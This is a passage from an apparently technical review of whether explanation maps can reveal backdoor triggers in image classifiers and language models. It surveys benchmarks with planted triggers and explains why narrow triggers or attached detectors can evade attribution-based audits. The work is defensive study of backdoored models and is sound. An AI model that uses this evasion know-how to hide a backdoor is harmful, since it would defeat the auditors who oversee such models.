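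Some methods compute a score for each pixel and then average the scores within patches. This does dilute a small trigger, but it also dilutes the speckle. If the speckle is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over n pixels divides it by √n. A trigger that fills a share q of the patch, with equal scores on all its pixels, keeps that share of its signal. Averaging therefore makes the trigger stand out more when

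q > 1/√n

For a patch of 1,024 pixels, averaging raises the trigger's contrast only if the trigger covers more than 32 of them, the area of a square just under 6 pixels wide. The contrast of a 3-by-3 trigger falls to 28% of its original value, while the contrast of a 20-by-20 trigger rises 12.5-fold. In practice the gain will be smaller because the speckle on neighbouring pixels is partly correlated. The trigger's own scores may also cancel if they differ in sign.

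*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which groups pixels before it computes any scores. LIME divides the picture into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and makes many copies with random super-pixels greyed out. It runs the classifier on each copy and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which super-pixels are present, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution. Because LIME removes whole patches and needs no gradients, it can handle a saturated trigger unless the trigger is grey.

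The result depends on where the super-pixel boundaries fall. If a super-pixel contains a whole sticker and nothing else, the explanation assigns it the sticker's full effect, and the auditor sees the sticker's outline. If the super-pixel also contains some sky, the explanation highlights that sky too.

A trigger can also be spread over several super-pixels. If the backdoor needs all k of them, and LIME keeps each one in half of the copies and weights all copies equally, the best linear fit gives each super-pixel A/2^(k−1), where A is the backdoor's full effect. Each super-pixel gets half of the effect when there are two and an eighth when there are four. A pattern that needs fifty super-pixels effectively vanishes from the map.

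In *AttributionLab*, whether LIME passed depended on how the picture was divided. With super-pixels from SAM, a large segmentation model, it passed at pass marks of both 0.5 and 0.6. With the older Quickshift algorithm it passed only at 0.5, and with Felzenszwalb's algorithm it failed at both. The coloured patches in these pictures had fairly clear outlines, which suits a good segmentation model, but a faint trigger has no outline for the model to follow.

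*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise and partly covered objects also disturb the super-pixels, and lets users draw the regions by hand. Drawing them would help an auditor who already suspects a particular sticker. But no choice of regions helps with a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a photo filter. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a behaviour that the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain. To test for it, the auditor would have to add and remove the sepia tone itself.

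## Tests in which the trigger is in the input

The triggers in the calculations so far were invented, and those that networks learn may behave differently. Several groups have therefore planted triggers in trained networks and checked whether attribution methods can locate the trigger in a picture that contains it, which is the easiest case for an auditor.

### Why a planted trigger works as an answer key

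It is normally hard to tell whether an attribution is correct. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) call this a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*: judging an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

A common substitute is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the prediction falls. But the damaged picture looks nothing like the network's training data, and that alone may change the prediction. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by retraining the network on the damaged pictures. Cai and colleagues found another flaw in that test, which is that pixels with large negative scores remain, although they may contain a lot of information about the object. The retrained network can learn from them, which makes the attribution method look worse than it is.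 Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad never give negative scores, so this flaw may partly explain why they did so much better than the signed average in that test.

A planted trigger avoids these difficulties. The experimenters know which pixels they changed and still have the originals, so they can remove the trigger by putting those back, which leaves an ordinary photograph with no holes in it. They also need to train the backdoored network only once, however many attribution methods they compare.

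The same idea applies to methods that trace a prediction back to the training data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test that placed 3-by-3 black-and-white triggers, a different one for each class, on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each triggered test picture, the methods had to find the poisoned training examples that caused the network's wrong answer. Several of the best methods were statistically indistinguishable at ranking these examples.

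For maps, the answer key is correct only if the network relies on the whole trigger and nothing else, which is a doubtful assumption.

### Thirty-six backdoored networks

Lin and colleagues planted triggers in 36 ImageNet classifiers, which were VGG16, ResNet-50 or AlexNet networks. In half of them, the trigger was a single grey-scale square, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either always in the bottom right corner or at random. Each of the other networks had eight triggers, which differed in colour, shape or texture, and each trigger caused a different wrong label. They stamped the triggers on 100 test pictures and applied seven attribution methods to the ones that a network misclassified.

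To score a map, they drew a box B′ around its highlighted area and compared it with the box B around the true trigger:

overlap = area of (B ∩ B′) / area of (B ∪ B′)

This is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't touch. They also replaced everything inside B′ with the original pixels and counted how often the network then gave the correct label. The table shows both results, the overlap first and then the share of restored predictions, for some of the single-trigger networks:

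| Network and trigger | Raw gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 20 pixels, corner | 0.54 / 73% | 0.26 / 63% | 0.56 / 98% |
| VGG16, 60 pixels, corner | 0.27 / 24% | 0.22 / 24% | 0.43 / 60% |
| ResNet-50, 20 pixels, corner | 0.26 / 56% | 0.16 / 100% | 0.57 / 97% |
| ResNet-50, 60 pixels, corner | 0.64 / 97% | 0.74 / 92% | 0.50 / 81% |
| AlexNet, 60 pixels, random | 0.74 / 98% | 0.15 / 40% | 0.42 / 64% |

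No method is best in every case. Across all 18 single-trigger networks, the mean overlap was 0.46 for the raw gradient, 0.43 for LIME and 0.31 for Grad-CAM, but the ranking changes with the network. A larger trigger can be easier or harder to outline.

Grad-CAM, which averages gradients over the positions of a coarse grid, failed in two opposite ways. On ResNet-50, its highlighted box contained the whole trigger, but its overlap of 0.16 with the 20-pixel square implies that the box was about 50 pixels wide. Restoring such a box removes the trigger every time, but the map doesn't show an auditor where in the box the trigger is. On VGG16 and AlexNet, Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area within the trigger, and restoring that area left the backdoor working.

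Lin and colleagues credit LIME, which scores whole regions of the picture, with uncovering the entire trigger. It did so on many individual pictures, and it restored the most predictions in 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers. But its mean overlap with the trigger did not exceed 0.70 for any network, and it was below 0.2 for triggers that differed in shape.

The two measures have opposite biases, and both affect how a smoothed map would score. The restoration rate favours vague maps. If a map highlighted the whole picture, its box would cover every pixel, and replacing them all would restore the original photograph in full. Lin and colleagues also counted the pixels that still differed from the original, and that count would be zero, a perfect score.

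The overlap, on the other hand, is sensitive to any stray mark. Suppose a map outlines a 20-pixel square exactly but also has one speck 60 pixels further up and to the left. The box has to include the speck, so it grows to 80 by 80 pixels, and the overlap drops from 1 to 0.06.

Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by finding the highlighted area with a standard edge-detection algorithm, whose first step is to blur the map. The "raw gradient" scores are therefore for a blurred raw gradient. Unlike SmoothGrad, this blur mixes neighbouring pixels, so it removes isolated specks but could just as easily remove a trigger one or two pixels wide. The experiment could not reveal such a loss because the smallest trigger in the single-trigger networks had 400 pixels. The seven methods did not include SmoothGrad or integrated gradients.

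### The same test with different scoring

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) showed how much the scoring matters in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, where they repeated the test with two scoring rules. They used smaller pictures, from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs, and a ResNet-18 network with triggers of two shapes. The first rule was the original. For the second, they took absolute values in every gradient method, selected as many top-scoring pixels as the trigger had, and compared those pixels directly with the trigger, without a box.

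The table gives each method's average rank among the seven, where 1 is best. Occlusion slides a blank window over the picture and records how far the class score falls at each position.

| Method | CIFAR-10, original scoring | CIFAR-10, new scoring | Traffic signs, original scoring | Traffic signs, new scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 6.50 | 1.25 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
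| Raw gradient | 5.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |

LIME moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. On the same network, its overlap with a square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Ya and colleagues attribute most of the change to selecting a fixed number of pixels instead of using a fixed brightness threshold, which selects very different numbers of pixels in different maps.

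With the new rule, the overlap also has a simple meaning. If k of the M selected pixels lie on a trigger of M pixels, the overlap is k/(2M − k), so the share of the trigger that the map finds is

k/M = 2 · overlap / (1 + overlap)

The raw gradient's overlap for the same corner square was 0.212, which means that it found about 35 per cent of the trigger's pixels.

The results for the gradient methods warrant some caution because, under the new scoring, those for the raw gradient and guided backpropagation matched to three decimal places for all eight combinations of trigger and dataset. The two methods should produce different maps, so the code may have computed the same one twice.

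Ya and colleagues had a deeper objection to using the attacker's trigger as the ground truth. They searched the backdoored networks for other patterns that produce the attacker's answer, starting from 1,000 random patterns. Many of the patterns they found lay far from the real trigger and worked better than it did. The network may also have learned only part of the trigger. A map that highlights only that part would be right about the network but would overlap little with the full trigger. Lin and colleagues had noticed that networks may not use the whole trigger, and gave this as a reason for measuring restored predictions as well.

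To fix this, Ya and colleagues searched at each training step for a pattern that activated the backdoor but overlapped little with the real trigger, and trained the network to label pictures containing that pattern correctly. On CIFAR-10, this reduced a measure of the distance between the recovered patterns and the real trigger from 3,979 to 23. The network's accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 91.7 to 78.3 per cent, which is acceptable for a network used only to test explanations.

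With these stricter networks, LIME came first, occlusion second and feature ablation (which blanks out fixed groups of pixels) third on both datasets. Ordinary backdoors on CIFAR-10 gave the same order. The new scoring therefore changed the ranking much more than the cleaner answer key did.

### SmoothGrad in the BackX benchmark

SmoothGrad's turn came with BackX, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, proposed. It tests nine attribution methods on three image datasets and works much like the previous tests: plant a backdoor, explain the network's answer to a triggered picture, and compare the highest-scoring pixels with the trigger. The main measure is trigger recall:

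trigger recall = trigger pixels among the highest-scoring pixels / all trigger pixels

Some of the triggers are visible patterns. Others are invisible and specific to the input, so each picture gets its own faint pattern. An auditor can't find such a trigger by looking for a mark that several misclassified pictures share.

SmoothGrad was among the best methods at locating triggers, and region-based maps generally did worse. Their weaker results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which pooling over a patch dilutes a trigger that covers only a small part of it.

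Yang and colleagues ran SmoothGrad with 50 samples and a noise scale of 0.15. They took absolute values as a post-processing step, after averaging had already cancelled opposite signs. This version of SmoothGrad is the most likely to erase a sharp trigger, so its success is evidence that the triggers in BackX were not sharp enough to be erased at this noise scale.

Taking absolute values at the end is reasonable if the aim is to locate a trigger. When a black square makes the model choose the attacker's class, brightening the square's pixels lowers that class's score, so their derivatives are negative. A signed ranking would put these pixels last, although they are the most important.

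The sign can also depend on which output the attribution explains. Suppose a feature adds 1 point to the score for "tench" and 3 points to the score for the only other class. The feature raises the "tench" score but lowers the probability of "tench", because the other class gains more. Cai and colleagues show that this also happens with more than two classes. Yang and colleagues list both the post-processing and the choice of output among the reasons that comparisons between attribution methods are unreliable.

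More visible triggers were not easier to find. This may seem odd, but a map shows how the network's score responds, and human eyesight plays no part in that. In the earlier example of a threshold trigger (width 0.05, or about 0.158 after blurring with a noise scale of 0.15), an input 0.15 past the threshold has a smoothed gradient of 1.6A, where A is the number of points that the backdoor adds. At 0.30 past the threshold, it is only 0.42A. Raising a trigger's contrast can push the input further onto the flat part of the curve, so the trigger gets easier to see in the picture and harder to see in the map. (A network trained on the stronger pattern might set its threshold higher, which would offset this.)

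For similar reasons, an invisible trigger need not be a sharp one. The earlier pattern changes every value of a colour picture by 0.001, and SmoothGrad's noise on each value is 150 times larger. But if the network adds up the evidence from all the values, the pattern moves that sum by 0.39 and the noise by only about 0.15, so the trigger can still work in most of the noisy copies. Whether the trigger survives depends on how the network combines the pixels, which a benchmark that varies visibility doesn't measure.

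BackX also used only one noise scale, so its result can't show whether the triggers would have been easier to find at σ = 0.05 or would have disappeared at σ = 0.30.

### Comparison with an edge detector

A pasted trigger usually has clear edges, and a map might highlight those edges without revealing anything about the network. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, for instance, raw gradients on VGG16 tended to mark only the outlines of the larger squares. To test for this, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared attribution methods with a simple edge detector, which uses only the image.

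They planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50. Four of them were patches 64 pixels wide: a smiley, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. The others were visual styles, such as jaguar fur over the whole picture, and ordinary objects, such as a fork. Only the patches occupy a known area in every picture, so they were the only triggers that could be used to check whether an explanation map highlights the right place. The patches worked on 92 to 98 per cent of validation pictures.

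Casper and colleagues ran 16 methods from the Captum library on 100 pictures with these patches, using the ResNet-50 and a VGG19 with the same triggers. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. The raw gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling beat it on average, but not by much. SmoothGrad was not among the methods they listed.

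The correlation measure favours maps that spread their scores evenly over the patch. The patch covers about 8 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. A map that scores only the patch's outermost ring of pixels, all equally, has a correlation of 0.24 with the mask, although every highlighted pixel belongs to the trigger. A map that highlights only a random tenth of the patch's pixels gets 0.30. Blurring this second map so that its scores spread evenly inside the patch raises the correlation towards 1, even though blurring adds no information about the network.

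Occlusion may have benefited from this, because it blanks out a whole window at a time and so tends to produce filled areas. The signs of the scores may also have mattered. Captum returns absolute values for the raw gradient by default but keeps the signs for integrated gradients, where negative scores on some of the trigger's pixels would lower the correlation. This could help explain why integrated gradients was not among the methods that beat the edge detector on average.

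These effects only partly explain the methods' poor results. A patch 64 pixels wide that changes nearly every answer should be easy to find, yet most of the methods did little better than a procedure that ignores the network. The comparison also raises doubt about the other benchmarks, because an overlap of 0.5 is much less impressive if an edge detector would get 0.4. A useful check would be to explain the same triggered picture on a network without the backdoor. If that network's map highlights the patch just as strongly, the highlight is not evidence of a backdoor.

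Casper and colleagues also question how useful such maps are in practice, because somebody who already has pictures that set off the backdoor may learn as much by looking through them. For example, if ten misclassified photographs all contain the same smiley, a person can probably spot the trigger without a map. This argument is strong for visible triggers but much weaker for the invisible ones in BackX. The rest of Casper and colleagues' benchmark tests tools that generate suspicious patterns from the network itself, without any triggered pictures. People looked at the patterns and tried to recognise the trigger. The researchers found that these tools achieved more with less information, though there was much room for improvement.

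### Triggers that have no place in the input

A trigger word is the text equivalent of a patch. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a simple integrated-gradients check on a classifier that gives the attacker's answer whenever a text begins with the meaningless token "cf". The attribution is correctly concentrated on "cf".

The paper's own backdoor is triggered by any input that is long enough, whatever its words. No single token stands out in its attribution. The scores are higher around and after the point where the text becomes long enough, but this pattern would probably help only somebody who already suspects a length trigger. *MetaBackdoor* describes the attribution as a qualitative aid that doesn't establish the cause. The experimenters changed the inputs in controlled ways to find out which signal sets off the backdoor.

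A similar difficulty arises when the attribution scores a model's internal parts. The experimenters know the trigger but not which parts of the network respond to it, so they have no answer key. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a language model with a backdoor involving answers in French. The study uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. The attribution of a feature is

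|h · ∂M/∂h|

where h is the feature's activation and M is a measure of the model's output. This approximates how much M would change if one removed the feature, using only the slope at the current activation. It can therefore underrate a saturated feature, just as the raw gradient does with a saturated pixel.

Three candidate trigger features had attribution scores among the 20 highest on 92, 92 and 68 per cent of 50 test prompts. But in the model's late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps to produce French words, even if changing it gives no control over the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* therefore treats attribution as supporting evidence for two more direct tests, which are removing a feature and changing its strength to see what the model does.

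### The missing test with sharp triggers

The triggers in these benchmarks generally still work after being altered. In one AlexNet example from Lin and colleagues, the map located a small trigger almost perfectly, but after they replaced the highlighted pixels with the original ones, the few trigger pixels left still produced the attacker's answer. A trigger that required an exact match would have stopped working long before that. Half of their networks also had to recognise the trigger anywhere in the picture. Casper and colleagues deliberately made their patches tolerant of change by varying the colours, adding Gaussian noise to the pixels and blurring the edges before training. A network that has learned a patch from noisy examples will probably still recognise it when SmoothGrad adds noise, as the steady answers around triggers in *Backdoor Smoothing* also suggest.

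SmoothGrad's good result in BackX is evidence that it can locate ordinary, tolerant triggers, but weak evidence about triggers that an attacker has deliberately made narrow.

No published benchmark appears to have varied both the sharpness of the trigger and the amount of smoothing. BackX includes SmoothGrad and varies the trigger's visibility, but it keeps the noise scale fixed. Ya and colleagues varied how much their triggers generalise, but they did not test SmoothGrad or any other method that averages over noisy copies of the input. Their training also penalises patterns that overlap little with the trigger, but a noisy copy of the trigger covers exactly the same pixels, so the resulting backdoors may tolerate noise as well as ordinary ones do.

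A small change to that training would fill the gap. Experimenters could stamp some pictures with slightly wrong versions of the trigger and train the network to give these pictures their correct labels. Varying how wrong these versions are would produce triggers of different widths. For each network, the experimenters could then measure SmoothGrad's trigger recall at several noise scales and compare it with the recall of the raw gradient and an edge detector. If the earlier calculations apply to trained networks, SmoothGrad's recall should stay high while the noise scale is below the trigger's width and drop sharply above it. The drop should occur at a smaller noise scale for triggers in which many pixels have to match.

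## Tests in which the trigger is missing from the input

Most auditors have no picture that contains the trigger, so the benchmarks in the previous section test attribution methods under unusually good conditions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the harder case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted spurious signals rather than backdoors. A spurious signal is a mark that accompanies one class in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the task. A network can learn the mark as a shortcut, and the mark then works much like a trigger.

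### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds. In each task, they altered the training pictures of one class by adding a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or by blurring the background. For the hand X-rays, they altered the pre-puberty class.

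They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut by adding the signal to pictures that a network assigned to other classes and counting how often its answer switched to the altered class. They classed a network as defective if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class.

The attribution methods were the raw gradient, SmoothGrad (with the usual 50 samples and a noise scale of 15 per cent), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by structural similarity and asked three questions:

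- If the auditor knows the signal, can the map confirm it? This measure compares the defective network's map of a picture containing the signal with the true answer, a map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- If she doesn't know the signal, will anything alert her? This one compares the defective and sound networks' maps of a picture without the signal. A high value is bad, because the defective network's map looks normal.
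- Could the map raise a false alarm? Here both networks get a picture with the signal. A high value is bad, because the sound network's map looks like the defective one's. A variant compares the sound network's map with the map that highlights only the signal.

The results for the hand X-rays and the hospital tag were:

| Measure | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
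|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Signal unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the signal-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Smoothing made little difference. SmoothGrad's values stayed within 0.06 of the raw gradient's across all three tasks, with either the tag or the blur. Whether the tag was in the picture mattered far more. The maps largely matched the true answer when the tag was present, but they had no tag to highlight when it was missing, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could then reliably reveal the defect.

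The second and third rows are a fairer test of the tag's effect than the first two, because both compare a defective network's map with a sound one's. The first row instead compares a map with an ideal answer, so it can't be compared directly with the second. Adding the tag raised the similarity of the SmoothGrad maps from 0.39 to 0.55, making the two networks' maps harder to tell apart, apparently because both highlighted the tag.

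All the methods did badly on the blurred background, even when it was present. For the hand X-rays, the similarity to the true answer was 0.21 for the raw gradient and 0.20 for SmoothGrad. The measure may explain part of these low scores, because the true answer covers the whole background evenly, and a speckled map would match it poorly even if most of the speckles were in the right area. The appendix also reports 0.70 and 0.84 for what appears to be the same comparison under another name, so it is unclear how badly the methods did.

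### Sound networks highlight the signal too

A bright tag on the map is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag, even for an auditor who already suspects it. In the last row of the table, a defective network's SmoothGrad map had a similarity of 0.66 to the map that highlights only the tag, compared with 0.53 for a sound network's map. For the dog breeds, the raw gradient matched the tag slightly better in the sound networks (0.76) than in the defective ones (0.71).

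Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found the same problem in a larger experiment. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the first condition, on half of each in the second, and on no images in the third. The first group of networks used the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well they separated the classes, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the answer.

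The maps hardly reflected this. When the watermark was in a test picture, its pixels received roughly twice the average importance in all three conditions, including for networks trained without watermarks. When the watermark was missing, the same pixels received about average importance in all three. Whether the watermark had been informative or useless during training explained at most 3 per cent of the variation. Clark and colleagues tested integrated gradients and four other methods, but not SmoothGrad. They attribute the results mainly to how much the watermark stands out.

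### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group received a warning that the model might rely on spurious signals, and the other did not. The median ratings were:

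| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With SmoothGrad, the median rating for the defective model was 3, the middle of the scale, whether or not people had the warning. They were less willing to recommend the model than the control group was, but they didn't reject it. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses to test, such as the tag, so they are most useful to somebody who knows what to test.

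Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective for people without the warning. This is fair if "effective" means that people reject the model. But the SmoothGrad group rated the defective model a point lower than the sound one, and the difference from the control group was statistically significant among people without the warning. The maps may have made people somewhat more cautious without showing them what was wrong.

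### How different are two sound networks?

The result for unknown signals depends on how one interprets a similarity of 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues use a rule of thumb that values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity. By that rule, the defective network's maps of clean pictures looked quite different from the sound network's, which should have alerted the auditor.

A low similarity between two networks' maps shouldn't raise suspicion if the maps of two sound networks differ just as much. Ye and Farnia's experiments showed that smoothed maps from independently trained networks often have little in common. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) measured this on chest X-rays by training two networks of the same design and comparing their SmoothGrad maps. The average structural similarity was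 0.176 for networks that detect a collapsed lung and 0.270 for networks that detect pneumonia. A similarity of 0.39 is higher than both, so by this comparison it would be no cause for concern.

But the background can vary a lot. For *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks for each of nine diagnoses from heart recordings, changing only the random starting weights. The average correlation between SmoothGrad maps was 0.82, the highest of 12 methods, most of which scored between 0.41 and 0.65. Correlation and structural similarity are different measures, so 0.82 and 0.39 are not comparable. Some of the agreement also came from the recordings themselves, because SmoothGrad maps still somewhat resembled the originals after Arends and colleagues randomised all of a network's weights.

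The baseline therefore has to come from the same task, network design, attribution method and similarity measure as the suspect comparison. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have compared the defect-free ones with each other, but they don't report the result of that comparison. Without it, their experiment can't show whether the clean maps contained a sign of the defect.

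An auditor could turn this comparison into a statistical test. Suppose she has k sound networks trained in the same way as the suspect, and the suspect's maps have the lowest average similarity to the rest. If the suspect is also sound, the chance of this is 1/(k + 1), which is about 17 per cent with five sound networks and 5 per cent with 19. A positive result would show only that the suspect is unusual, which could have an innocent cause such as longer training.

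*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a more refined test of this kind. It divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, and compares the rankings of three models over a whole dataset. Instead of judging single maps by eye, it uses a permutation test, which shuffles the data to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The method suits a signal with a fixed position better than one that moves around.

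### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, responded to the pessimistic result by replacing the similarity measure. They trained a second network to classify explanations as coming from a defective or a sound model. The score is this classifier's accuracy on explanations from models not used in its training, where 0.5 is chance.

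The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of both kinds of model, the lowest possible average loss of such a classifier, in bits, is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. The divergence is 0 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they don't overlap. Real classifiers' losses were too far above this minimum to give a good estimate of the divergence, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

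They used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and three signals: a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each signal they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models. Seventy of each supplied maps for training the classifier, and the other thirty supplied maps for testing it. The maps came from integrated gradients. These are the scores for pictures without the signal:

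| Signal | dSprites, signal's class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, signal's class | 3dshapes, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.84 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Maps of clean pictures can contain a lot of information about a defect. On 3dshapes, the classifier was almost always right, even on maps of pictures from classes that had never had the signal, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that would alert a person.

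The structural similarity between the defective and sound models' maps did not reveal this. For the square on 3dshapes it was 0.83, which counts as high, yet the classifier separated the two kinds of map perfectly. Cardozo and colleagues also tried made-up explanations. A perfect explainer, which highlights the place where a missing stripe would be, had a similarity of 0.991, and random noise had 0.996. On clean pictures of the signal's class, the classifier scored 0.94 for the perfect explainer and 0.52 for the noise. Maps can therefore differ clearly despite a high similarity, and two sound networks can also produce maps with a low similarity.

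This result counters the claim that clean-input maps hold no information about a defect, but it is much less useful to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. The paper's title refers to "unknown" spurious correlations, but the classifier learned from 70 models with exactly the signal that it later had to detect. Cardozo and colleagues don't report training it on the square and testing it on the stripe, which would be closer to an audit. An auditor would also need enough suitable data to train scores of models. The simple shapes are another limitation, and the experiment didn't include SmoothGrad, so it doesn't show whether smoothing would have removed the information.

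A backdoor should also leave weaker traces because its trigger's absence is much less informative than the signal's absence in these experiments. If four fifths of the dogs and one fifth of the cats have a watermark, as in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, a picture without one has only a 20 per cent chance of showing a dog. Checking that spot therefore helps the network classify every picture. But if an attacker adds 100 poisoned pictures to a training set of 10,000 that is evenly divided among ten classes, the attacker's class makes up 10.9 per cent of the whole set and 10.0 per cent of the pictures without the trigger. These shares are almost the same, so the network would gain little accuracy by treating clean pictures differently.

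### Why a clean picture need not show a trace

An attacker who controls a network's weights can attach a separate trigger detector to a clean network. When the trigger is missing from the input, the detector is inactive and adds nothing to the raw gradient, so a map of that gradient cannot reveal it.

SmoothGrad samples gradients a little way from the input, but usually not far enough to reach the trigger. Suppose the toy bright-square detector has a square of one pixel, which is black in the clean picture. The detector's steep band lies between 0.5 and 0.6, more than three σ away at the usual noise scale of 0.15. The smoothed gradient on the pixel is about 0.04, compared with 100 inside the band. With 50 noisy copies, there is a 98 per cent chance that none lands in the band, in which case the detector contributes nothing to the map.

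Integrated gradients with a black baseline also gives the black pixel a score of zero. With a white baseline, the path starts with the detector fully on and ends with it off, so the pixel gets a score of −10 for "tench" in any picture where it is black. The trigger shows up in a clean picture because the baseline contains it. An auditor could try several plain baselines with little compute, one class at a time, but this works only for detectors that a plain image happens to activate, not for one that needs an exact match to a complicated pattern.

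Backdoors that enter through poisoned data are less separate from the rest of the network than an attached detector is, because training adjusts all the weights together. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, describe one trace this can leave. Each of their pictures had two halves, one with a handwritten digit and the other with a meaningless square pattern, in random order. The raw gradient of ordinary networks highlighted both halves. They attribute this to "feature leakage", in which the map highlights places where the digit appears in other training pictures, even if it isn't there in this one.

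Leakage is an error in an explanation of why a network recognised a particular digit, but it could help an auditor find a trigger, because maps of clean pictures might highlight the corner where the trigger usually sits. A trigger may leak less than the digit did, though, because it may appear in very few training pictures, whereas the digit was in each half about half of the time. The leakage also disappeared in adversarially trained networks, whose maps highlighted only the digit. Smoothing also makes a model less responsive to small changes, so it might remove the leakage too, but that would need testing.

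*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and treat non-interacting features separately. For any behaviour that a network might have when one feature varies near x, and any score for that feature, a sufficiently rich class of networks contains one with both. A score of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the network ignores a pixel. Without further assumptions about the network, a test based only on such scores can do no better than guessing in the worst case.

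The raw gradient is exempt from this theorem only for changes small enough that the network is nearly linear. In experiments with changes of up to 10 per cent of a feature's range, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than chance on tabular data. On three image datasets, they and all the other methods were close to chance.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply changing the input many times and watching the output. For ten known pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1 per cent change in output with over 90 per cent probability, if the output can't change faster than the input. Sharp triggers violate that condition, and the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels. An auditor who doesn't know which pixels to change needs something to guide the search. SmoothInv uses the smoothed gradient for this, altering a clean picture repeatedly until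 the trigger starts to work.

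## Averaging over many prompts

An auditor may have a month of users' prompts and suspect that a few of them trigger a backdoor, without knowing which. She will probably look for the parts of the model that matter across all the prompts, as researchers do when they look for the circuit behind a behaviour. Most researchers average over prompts when they do this, and the average can hide a mechanism that acts on only a few of them.

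### From scores to a circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. It treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. The connections carry the output of one node to later ones. GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 connections, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters has about a million. The procedure has five steps:

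1. Collect prompts for one task, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".
2. Pair each prompt with an altered version that lacks the decisive cue. In the example, a random name replaces the second "John".
3. For every connection and every prompt, estimate how much the model's answer depends on the signal that the connection carries.
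4. Average each connection's scores over all the prompts.
5. Keep the connections with the largest averages, for instance the top 5 per cent.

The direct way to do step 3 is to swap in the signal from the altered prompt and run the model again, once for each connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a cheaper approximation that uses gradients:

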